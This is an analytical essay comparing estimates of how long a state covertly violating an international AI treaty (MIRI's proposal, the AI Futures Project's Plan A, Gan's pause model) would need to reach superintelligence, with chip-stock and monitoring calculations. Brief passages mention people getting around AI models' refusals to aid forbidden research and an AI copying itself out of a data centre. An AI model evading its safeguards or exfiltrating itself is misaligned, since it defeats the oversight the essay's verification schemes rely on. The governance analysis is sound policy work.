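The agreement contains one breakout figure in years, but for a policy that MIRI decided against. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, MIRI says, a country that wanted superintelligence might first have to spend ten years or longer building data centres and a chip supply. This estimate is for a country that starts with no AI chips and no means of making them. It covers only the time needed to build the infrastructure, so training and research would take additional time.

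MIRI doesn't show a calculation for the decade. It argues that making advanced chips is slow and hard to hide, and that very few companies can do it. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main processors for the world's AI chips. But China has the beginnings of its own supply chain, and a country that kept some equipment or experienced engineers would presumably need less time.

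The estimate also assumes that algorithms do not improve. If they do, a country could manage with fewer or older chips, so dismantling the chip supply would not remove the need for limits on research. One participant in the debate over such plans guesses, without a published model, that heavy restrictions on the chip supply would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research stayed legal.

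MIRI rejects dismantling the chips because it thinks inspectors can track them and verify their use, in which case the extra breakout time is not clearly worth losing everything the chips are used for. Dismantling is more attractive to anyone who doubts that inspectors could find the smaller clusters.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objects to this approach. Under his group's Plan A, declared data centres would hold vast compute, so a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same 100,000 might give a country a decisive lead. He imagines a world in 2040 that has learned to live without AI chips and is still negotiating over how to restart. In this scenario, a covert project has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030, is a few years from fully automating AI research, and would probably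 have superintelligence a few years after that.

A stock of that size is not far-fetched. MIRI itself thinks that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

MIRI holds that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. This follows if any superintelligence built in secret would probably kill everyone, because having larger data centres would not protect the other side. Kokotajlo's objection concerns the advantage one country gains over another, which depends on the share. Dismantling the chip supply would remove most of the chips a violator could hide but make the rest more valuable.

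Progress in Kokotajlo's scenario is also slow. An improvement of 10 to 100 times in ten years is 26 to 58% a year, far below the threefold rate, and the project would take well over a decade from 2030 to reach superintelligence. He treats the question as open and says that dismantling the supply is plausibly as good as Plan A or better.

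## Chips gathered into inspected data centres: the estimate of more than a decade

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would let the world keep making AI chips rapidly, as long as nearly all of them are in data centres that the other side can inspect. According to the project's modelling, a state that cheated with hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. By comparison, the project estimates that China would need 12 months to catch up if there were no agreement.

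### The regime

*AI 2040* is a year-by-year story that its authors call a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that they give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening. In the story, companies would reach superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before the Automated Coder was due, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

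Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes three steps on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find out where the existing ones are, and move all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can enter. He thinks the first step is easy because the chip industry is concentrated. He thinks finding the existing chips is only slightly harder, because most are in data centres too big to hide and most of the others can be traced through sales records.

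According to Hamamoto, the scenario's count begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year it extends to every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That threshold is 175 times MIRI's cap for an unmonitored site. About 1% of past sales can't be traced to a final location. Satellite images locate half of these chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

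During the first year both countries stop all new training runs but keep using existing models. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres closely would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the equipment's initial cost at a few billion dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

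Research restarts in public in 2030. AI improves until 2035, when it matches the top human experts in every field, and then the countries pause again to work on safety. Meanwhile, they keep building data centres. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, about 300 times as many as at the start of 2029. A covert project gets none of the new chips unless it can also divert some from the monitored factories, so its share of the total shrinks every year.

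### How much a state could hide

In their supplement on covert projects, the authors consider a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. They estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a reader who quoted the supplement in a discussion with them. This is an 80% interval, so the authors think there is a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

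The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One of the authors replied that this figure did not account for detection. In the scenario branch that follows a Chinese covert project, the AI Futures Project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

Other percentages are in circulation too. The table converts them all to chips, using the world total of 200 million.

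| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.4% | The supplement, as the reader quoted it | What China could divert without clear evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 0.75% | The same reader, as a number of chips | The median, before detection | 1.5 million |
| 0.25% | An author of the plan, as a number of chips | What the covert project has in the scenario | 500,000 |
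| About 1% | The scenario, according to Hamamoto | The most each side thinks the other is hiding after a year | 2 million |
| 0.5% | The scenario, according to Hamamoto | Past sales still untraced after the satellite search | 1 million |
| 1.5% | Alexander on Astral Codex Ten | Existing chips that the two governments fail to trace | 3 million |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. An untraced chip may belong to a smuggler or be in a warehouse, so 0.5% and 1.5% are not estimates of what one government could assemble into a working project. The 1% is what inspectors would be willing to believe about the other side. The 1.5 million and 500,000 figures probably differ because the authors expect American intelligence to find some of the diverted chips, although the scenario may simply assume a less successful cheat.

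Alexander's 1.5% is harder to explain, since it lies above the top of the authors' interval. He attributes it to the supplement, while Hamamoto notes that the scenario's main text has only the 1%. Alexander first describes the figure as a share of all existing chips, but then writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in inspected sites. If the 1.5% refers to China's chips, and China has 20% of the world's compute (the share the scenario later gives it), the hidden stock is 600,000. This is close to the scenario's 500,000, so he may well have meant China's chips.

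Three million chips provide six times the compute of 500,000, which makes research about two and a half times as fast at Gan's research elasticity of 0.5.

Smugglers have probably moved chips on this scale already. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is more than the covert project has in the scenario. Inspectors would not necessarily miss chips that evaded export controls, and they would probably find those in large commercial data centres, but China would already have some smuggled chips to draw on.

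### Why one year's work would take more than ten

Alexander imagines that China has hidden its 1.5% and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He asks how long it would be before that AI could undergo an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and give China a decisive strategic advantage. He reports that the project's answer is "somewhere north of a decade".

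The estimate's endpoint is therefore military and political, and takes longer to reach than matching a halted leader. One reader used the scenario's covert branch to work out more specific dates, 2043 for top-expert-dominating AI and about 2044 for superintelligence. Those dates are 13 and 14 years after early 2030, when the plan is fully in place. The author who replied did not dispute them.

The reader was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do what companies do in about a year in the scenario's racing branch. In that branch, companies reach the Automated Coder in early 2030, top-expert-dominating AI late that year and superintelligence in early 2031.

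The slowdown was estimated from compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the compute everyone else was using for research when the race stopped. At Gan's elasticity, that would slow research by a factor of about 14, which is at least the right order of magnitude. The calculation leaves out much, including how AI speeds up its own development and how much the racing companies' compute would have grown.

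With a breakout time of 13 years, inspectors could take 12 years to find the project and still leave the other side a year to respond.

The authors are less sure of the estimate than Alexander's phrase might suggest. They wrote that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects while drafting the plan, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis. They were considering offering prizes for it.

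Chip failure would make the breakout time longer. A reader who preferred dismantling the chip supply pointed out that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and did not recall the supplement addressing this. If that is right, most of the original chips would fail well before 2043. The project would need replacements, and each attempt to get them would give inspectors another chance to detect it.

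### Ideas that leak

Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research. This makes it easier for outsiders to spot unsafe practices, but it also gives covert projects the published algorithms. Plan A accepts this drawback, arguing that data centres can be switched off, while algorithms tend to spread whatever governments do because they are information.

They therefore want AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, which a covert project can't copy. Where algorithms do improve, regulators would steer companies towards advances that a covert project would struggle to use, such as huge libraries of training environments, software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that only work at very large scale. Publication should also slightly reduce algorithmic research, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors will get for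 free.

According to a participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation rather than transparency. Another participant doubted that regulators could slow that progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an understaffed American agency noticing that an Indian company's new technique had made its models smarter, then spending months on complaints and diplomacy while everyone else adopted it.

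The estimate depends heavily on how much regulators slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose this compute would normally fall threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites. If regulators halve the speed of that progress, the compute needed still falls by a factor of about 240 in a decade, and 500,000 hidden chips can then do what took 120 million at the start, slightly more than the whole world was using for AI research in early 2029. If they slow it tenfold, the compute needed falls only threefold, and the hidden chips do the work of 1.5 million. The covert project becomes dangerous in about ten years or sooner in the first case, but the estimate of more than a decade looks sound in the second.

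A sudden breakthrough would be worse than steady progress. *AI 2040* describes an episode in which researchers think they could build AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data, and the news reaches companies worldwide. It acknowledges that this would greatly help any covert project. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether the model allowed for a project that rushed to develop a brainlike architecture. The reply was that abrupt improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses seem rare, and that nobody had shown why Plan A would make them more common.

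That is a fair point about the rate of discovery, but it leaves open what would happen if someone made one. Another reader observed that a human brain may need only about as much computing power as one H100, in which case even 500,000 hidden chips could run half a million brains. One of the authors replied that the comparison supports their approach of holding algorithms back, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. The reader then asked what would stop a covert project from discovering the forbidden algorithms for itself. Having little compute for experiments would slow the project down, but not by much if the idea needed few experiments.

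A covert project might also get help from legal AI. Companies under Plan A keep their customers' conversations private, and by the mid-2030s their models are as good as the best human experts. The main protection is that the models would refuse to help with forbidden research, but one critic in the discussion noted that people reliably find ways around such refusals. If they still could in 2035, the project could use legal compute as well as its hidden chips.

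A government would save even more time by stealing a model. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and with guards who search everyone who enters or leaves. The estimate of more than a decade depends on those precautions working against a government as well as an AI.

### A later start

In the scenario, the deal comes a year before the Automated Coder. One author has said that this timing looks very good for controlling covert projects and that an earlier deal would be even better. He would worry much more about covert projects if the deal came at the Automated Coder or later, deep into the intelligence explosion.

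In the racing branch, AI research runs at five times today's speed when the Automated Coder arrives, 25 times a few months later, and 250 times by the end of the year. A state that hid chips at that point could also hide the models. It would have less compute to run them than the racing companies, but it would skip the slow part of the work.

In the scenario, the deal is made in 2029, but Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, the deal would come after the milestone it was supposed to precede, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

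The plan also uses up most of the time the estimate allows. Alexander says that the countries should get what they want from the deal before a covert project could succeed. But superintelligence development restarts in 2040, only three years before the covert project's first milestone on the reader's dates. The authors reply that better monitoring and reliable lie detectors would make everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. They think inspectors would very probably find a project of 500,000 chips even without these, though they are less sure of that. One author puts the chance that such lie detectors are invented in the scenario at about two-thirds.

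Percentages that seem reassuring in 2029 also become less so as the chip stock grows. One critic quotes the plan's verification standard as 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of compute has been checked. With 60 billion H100-equivalents worldwide, the remaining 0.1% would be 60 million, or 120 times the covert project's stock. Most of those chips would presumably be in buildings known to inspectors. Even so, an estimate based on what a state could hide in 2029 is of little use for judging what it could misuse in 2034.

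### The chips that nobody hid

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A stops software progress just short of an intelligence explosion while countries keep accumulating declared chips that would help drive one. The extra compute may help with safety research while the deal holds, but governments can use the same chips for capability research if it collapses.

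In his calculation, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore go 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

| Deal collapses in | Growth in compute | Duration at Davidson's rate | Duration at Gan's elasticity of 0.5 |
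|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | Less than a day | 4 days |

Durations of a few days are hard to take literally, since some steps, such as a long training run or a physical experiment, may not shrink in proportion. The direction is still clear. The more strongly research depends on compute (Davidson's rate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7), the longer a covert project with few chips takes and the faster a state with all its declared chips can go. Assuming a strong dependence therefore makes Plan A look safer against secret cheating but more dangerous if a state withdraws.

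Davidson adds that unused software advances would also accumulate. After 2035, a departing state would already have top-expert-dominating AI, which is the endpoint in Gan's estimates. In the scenario's racing branch, getting from there to superintelligence takes only a few months.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the objection constructive. Kokotajlo raised the same problem in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, where he said that a failed deal might leave the racers with ten or even 100 times as much compute as before. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal, so that everyone goes back to roughly where they started.

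To make the threat credible, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them first. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. Hamamoto describes a more recent summary that mentions self-destruct switches on data centres.

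One reader objected that Mongolia's grid has only about 2 gigawatts of capacity. The reply was that the countries would build new power plants along with the data centres, as they would have to do anywhere. A more serious problem is that the destruction might come too late. If an intelligence explosion on the full stock of chips could take two weeks or less, a government that took a month to decide whether its rival had broken the deal might gain nothing by acting.

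Even prompt and complete destruction would only return the world to the hardware of 2029. The older chips would remain, and in the racing branch they are enough to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in about a year. The algorithms that companies had published since 2029 would also remain, and so might copies of the models. An open breakout could therefore still take a year or less. Gan, who tests Plan A with his own model, also estimates a year or less. The estimate of more than a decade doesn't conflict with this because it covers only secret cheating.

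One of the project's researchers has suggested a version of Plan A that restricts compute and relies less on slowing algorithmic progress. Governments might find this version easier to enforce, and if the agreement collapsed, there would be much less hardware to race with. But a covert project's chips would make up a larger share of the world's total, and algorithms would improve faster, so the covert breakout time would probably be shorter.

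## A pause while compute keeps growing: the estimate of a year or less

Plan A's breakout time is long because a covert project would have very few chips. Gan instead estimates how long a country would need if it secretly used all its chips. In his main example, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, and one of them is six months behind. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it reaches the leader's level in 12 months. If it starts after two years, it needs less than six months. The time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips while AI development is paused. He concludes that an agreement to pause has a time limit, which is about a year and a half on his main assumptions.

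### Why catch-up time shrinks

Under the agreement, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. The leader has just reached the Automated Coder, and the gap between the countries stays the same for as long as they comply. Compute doubles every six months, so at a research elasticity of 0.5, the speed at which either country could do research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times its initial compute, and its own research runs four times as fast.

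The weaker follower's catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74, because most of its early progress comes from diffusion, which extra chips do not speed up. A stronger follower, with the same six-month lag but the leader's compute and no diffusion, needs 4.4 months to catch up on the first day of the pause, 2.4 after a year and 1.2 after two.

If the pause went on indefinitely and compute kept growing, the model's catch-up time would fall towards zero. The real time couldn't get that low, because extra chips don't speed up every step, but delays from the steps they don't speed up matter little when catching up takes six months.

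The leader may not notice that it has less time, because its lead in capability has not changed. If inspectors can find any violation within ten months, they are fast enough at the start of the pause. A year later, a violator needs only 8.61 months to overtake the leader, so it could do so before inspectors found the violation.

A pause of less than 12 months avoids the problem, because it ends before any violator can catch up. But longer pauses reduce the risk more. Gan puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 27% with a mutual pause of 12 months, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. These figures build on the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% for development at full speed. They also assume that the first country to reach top-expert-dominating AI ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the probability is 79% with a 24-month pause and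 99% with a race.

### The agreement as a game

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would keep a long pause. He models the choice they face at a single review date. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors find a violation in time, the other country can restart its own programme.

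Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The payoff for each outcome is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe times the value of avoiding it, minus the country's loss from developing AI or from waiting.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
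|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The other breaks out and it keeps waiting | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

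Monitoring can change this only if a country that discovers a violation would respond. It would, because its payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

### The monitoring needed and the monitoring affordable

Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance that inspectors miss a violation for the whole response window of w months is e^(−mw). A violator gets 3.2 if they miss it and 1.0 if they find it in time, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

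e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Taking logarithms gives the minimum rate of findings:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting it is to break out. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0) and will not accept a larger loss from monitoring. That loss is set at 27 times the number of findings a month, so the most either country will accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

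The minimum and maximum are equal when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a violation costs more than the agreement is worth. The table shows how the margin disappears as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
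|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a violation, but neither government would pay for the inspections.

Gan describes month 18.9 as a boundary that holds for his chosen inputs and says it is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. An agreement could fail earlier because mutual racing remains an equilibrium of the game throughout. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat.

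The date matters only if the pause is long, because near the end of any pause a violator no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts. In a 36-month pause this happens from month 31.8, when the time left equals the catch-up time, so the dangerous stretch lasts about 13 months. A pause of just under 26 months would have no such stretch, because less than 6.89 months would remain by month 18.9. This is only a rough guide to a safe length, since the game doesn't define a value for a breakout interrupted by the end of the pause.

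### Deterrence with a 68% chance of success

Monitoring can deter a violation in this game even if it would usually fail to catch one in time. At the minimum rate, inspectors find a violation in time only 32% of the time, so a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. It would still gain nothing on average, because a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of a payoff of 1.0 give an expected payoff of 2.5, the same as for complying.

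A government might reasonably want a lower chance of a successful breakout, such as 10%. With a 12-month window, that would require 0.192 findings a month from inspectors, about three and a half times the most that either country will pay for. Even if the countries spent the maximum from the first day, a violator would have a 51% chance of success, and that chance would rise as the window shrank.

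The agreement therefore depends on both governments calculating as they do in the model. If one of them overestimates its chances of escaping detection, or values control more highly than its rival believes, it may cheat and will probably get away with it. MIRI expects any superintelligence built in secret to kill everyone.

### What moves the date

The table gives the last month in which cooperation can be supported when one input changes. The middle column shows how long the follower's catch-up time must be for the agreement to hold.

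| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| The leader's breakout also gets faster | 6.9 | 12.4 |
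| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, down from 81% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion | 6.9 | Never |

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. At half the cost, cooperation lasts long enough for the end of the pause to protect it. At twice the cost, deterrence needs a catch-up time of 13.8 months, but the follower's is only 12 months even on the first day. Cheaper monitoring could also preserve an agreement with a strong follower, whose catch-up time of 4.4 months would exceed the 3.4 months then needed.

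Each month the leader needs to restart its programme also shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader, the simulated probability of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%. Gan applies the same percentage cut to the 10% risk in his game, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more to prevent one. The gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. Gan presents the exercise only as an illustration of the size of the effect, because the 10% risk did not come from the simulation.

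The leader can also cheat, and the main example assumes the follower would then have 12 months to respond. But the leader's stock of chips is growing too, so after a year of the pause it could make the same progress in about seven months. Cooperation ends at month 12.4 if that much progress is enough for a decisive advantage, but still at month 18.9 if the leader has to reach top-expert-dominating AI.

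When countries have equal capability, one that cheats takes the lead at once, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress made in the first six months at full speed, no agreement can start. If it equals nine months' progress, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it equals the full 18 months' progress, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

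These cases matter for Plan A because the plan would make the two countries more alike. In the scenario, according to Forethought, the United States has ten times China's compute before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040. Companies also publish their algorithms, so China would have a smaller gap to close.

### Payoffs without evidence

Gan says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and he calls his other national values illustrative. The falling catch-up time comes from the physical model, but the date when cooperation ends also depends on these values and on the cost of monitoring.

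His most damaging test replaces the risks in the game with those from his own simulation. The main example puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% in a race and 10% with cooperation, while the simulation gives 80% and 2.3%. The higher risk from racing weakens the agreement, because a leader who discovered a violation would rather keep waiting than race. Inspections, however good, do not deter a follower that knows this.

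Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then last until month 10.4, a little over four months later. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less. The agreement then lasts about three days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

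The game also leaves out several things that would matter to governments. In the game, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and their findings are public. The only downside of monitoring is the resources it uses, although Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because letting in a rival's inspectors can itself threaten security. But Gan also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier because each government would have future gains to lose.

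### The 12-month starting point

The AI Futures Project chose the clock's starting value of 12 months by judgment rather than deriving it from the model. At the main example's monitoring cost, an agreement can never start if the catch-up time begins below 6.89 months, a value within the range that the measured US lead allows.

Gan also repeats the analysis with a slower takeoff, in which the leader at full speed needs 36 months instead of 18 to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Cooperation then ends at month 19.1 instead of 18.9, which shows that the rate of shrinkage barely depends on the speed of takeoff. But the test can't show whether the follower would catch up in 12 months, because he refits the model to keep that assumption, along with the follower's six-month lag.

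Forecasters also consider cases much slower than 36 months. The AI Futures Model forecasts he cites for this stretch have medians of nine to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A slow takeoff makes the pause less effective, because more dangerous development remains afterwards. A 36-month mutual pause leaves a 10.3% probability of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, mostly from the follower. Matched safety research cuts this to 1.5%.

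### A full programme in secret

The violator in this model runs the same research programme it would have run without an agreement, and goes unnoticed even though inspectors count chips and audit data centres in its country. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide only 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute in a covert project, according to a reader who quotes the estimate in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

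The same equations give much longer times if the follower can use only 1% of its chips, so that its own research runs at a tenth of the normal pace. If the hidden stock grows as fast as the rest, catching up from the first day takes about 25 months. If it doesn't grow, catching up takes about 35 months, and that time doesn't shrink as the pause continues, because a project that starts later has no more chips than one that starts now. Both estimates favor the violator, since they assume that a tiny project can absorb the leader's methods as quickly as a large one.

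A country could instead misuse its declared chips, which would give it the compute in the main example. But inspectors would know where those chips were and could check what they were doing. An inspection system that took 31 months on average to discover a country's entire AI programme running in declared data centres would be very poor. The main example therefore combines the compute of an open breakout with something like the detection odds of a small covert project. This combination fits best where inspectors can count chips but can't tell what the chips are computing.

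### Whether being overtaken is decisive

The game treats the follower as having won once it passes the level at which the leader stopped. Gan acknowledges that his physical model does not support this assumption by itself. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower takes the lead after 12 months. But the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6.

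The leader can recover because it restarts with 64 times the compute it had at the beginning, so research that would have taken 18 months takes 3.6 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. If the leader never restarted, the equations imply that the follower would reach top-expert-dominating AI about 48 months after it began to cheat, or about 27 months after if it began two years into the pause.

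So the follower breaks out in one year by one definition and four years by another. Gan says his game describes cases where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side reaches the final milestone. That might be true of a lead in cyberattack or weapons design. He accepts that if winning means finishing first, the follower's breakout in his main example is not decisive.

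This objection holds only if the follower is weak. A follower with as much compute as the leader would reach top-expert-dominating AI about 20 months after it started cheating, long before a 36-month pause ended, so the leader would need to discover the cheating in time.

### Slower growth in compute

The estimate of a year or less depends on compute continuing to grow during the pause, and it assumes a fast rate, with compute doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and that each further tenfold increase would add about a year to the time needed to build new capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year.

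By month 18.9, compute in the main example has grown about ninefold. At 2.2-fold a year, the same growth would take about 33 months, by which time a 36-month pause would be nearly over. This conversion is rough, but its direction agrees with one of Gan's own tests, in which compute doubles every three months instead of six and the last supportable date moves earlier, to month 10.9.

Plan A's own figures for compute growth are above the assumed rate in the early 2030s and below it from 2034. According to the plan's supplement, as quoted by Forethought, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. The plan's five-year pause begins in 2035. At the slower rates, ninefold growth would take between three and nine years, so compute might or might not grow that much before the planned restart in 2040.

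The model also covers an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's pause. It freezes the leader at the Automated Coder and ends at top-expert-dominating AI, where Plan A's pause begins. A violator in 2035 would be trying to get from there to superintelligence, with vastly more compute than either country has at the start of the model, so the 12-month estimate may be far too long. Gan's argument that the time shrinks as chips accumulate still applies, but his dates do not.

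Governments could also stop compute from growing. If it stayed constant during the pause, the model's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months however long the pause lasted. Gan takes the growth of compute as given and notes that a pause could itself change how much companies invest.

In an essay for Forethought written four months before Gan's paper, Tom Davidson leans towards this option. He would ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later if the ban turned out to be a mistake, but would find it very hard to destroy existing chips.

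Davidson sees two main drawbacks. A ban on new chips would push developers towards smaller, more efficient models whose reasoning nobody can read, and these are probably less safe than large models that reason in readable text. Software advances are also more likely than chips to reach covert projects.

Freezing the number of chips might not keep catch-up time constant either. The AI Futures Project points out that if governments ordered companies to use all their compute to serve customers, human engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently. The same number of chips would then do more work each year, and a violator could use the improvements too.

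## How chip stocks grew after 2023, and what that did to the estimates

By the end of 2023, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. By September 2026 the total was probably above 40 million. A state that hid 1% of these chips would have had about 16,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and more than 400,000 in September 2026. With the larger stock, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about four weeks instead of two years.

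### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Four early treaty proposals do not appear to estimate breakout time, meaning how many months or years a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. Shavit (2023) works out how many chips inspectors must sample to catch a forbidden run, and suggests monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can amass a large stock in secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI development globally above an agreed amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out ways for countries to check each other's claims.

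Breakout durations entered the debate only in 2025 and 2026, with MIRI's draft agreement, Plan A and Gan's model. No team appears to have made an estimate in 2023 and repeated it by the same method while the chip stock grew, so the effect of that growth on breakout time has to be worked out from the chip counts.

### The world's stock of AI chips

The best public series comes from Epoch AI, which estimates quarterly sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. The table adds up its median estimates from the start of 2022.

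| Date | H100-equivalents sold since 2022 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 million | Sum of quarterly medians |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | Sum of quarterly medians |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | Sum of quarterly medians |
| September 2025 | 16.5 million | Sum of quarterly medians |
| End of 2025 | About 21 million | Three times the end-2024 total |
| September 2026 | About 43 million | 2.6 times the September 2025 total |

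The last two rows are extrapolations. The tripling in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the 2.6-fold growth comes from a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Projecting quarterly sales forward instead gives about 45 million for September 2026, so the two methods roughly agree.

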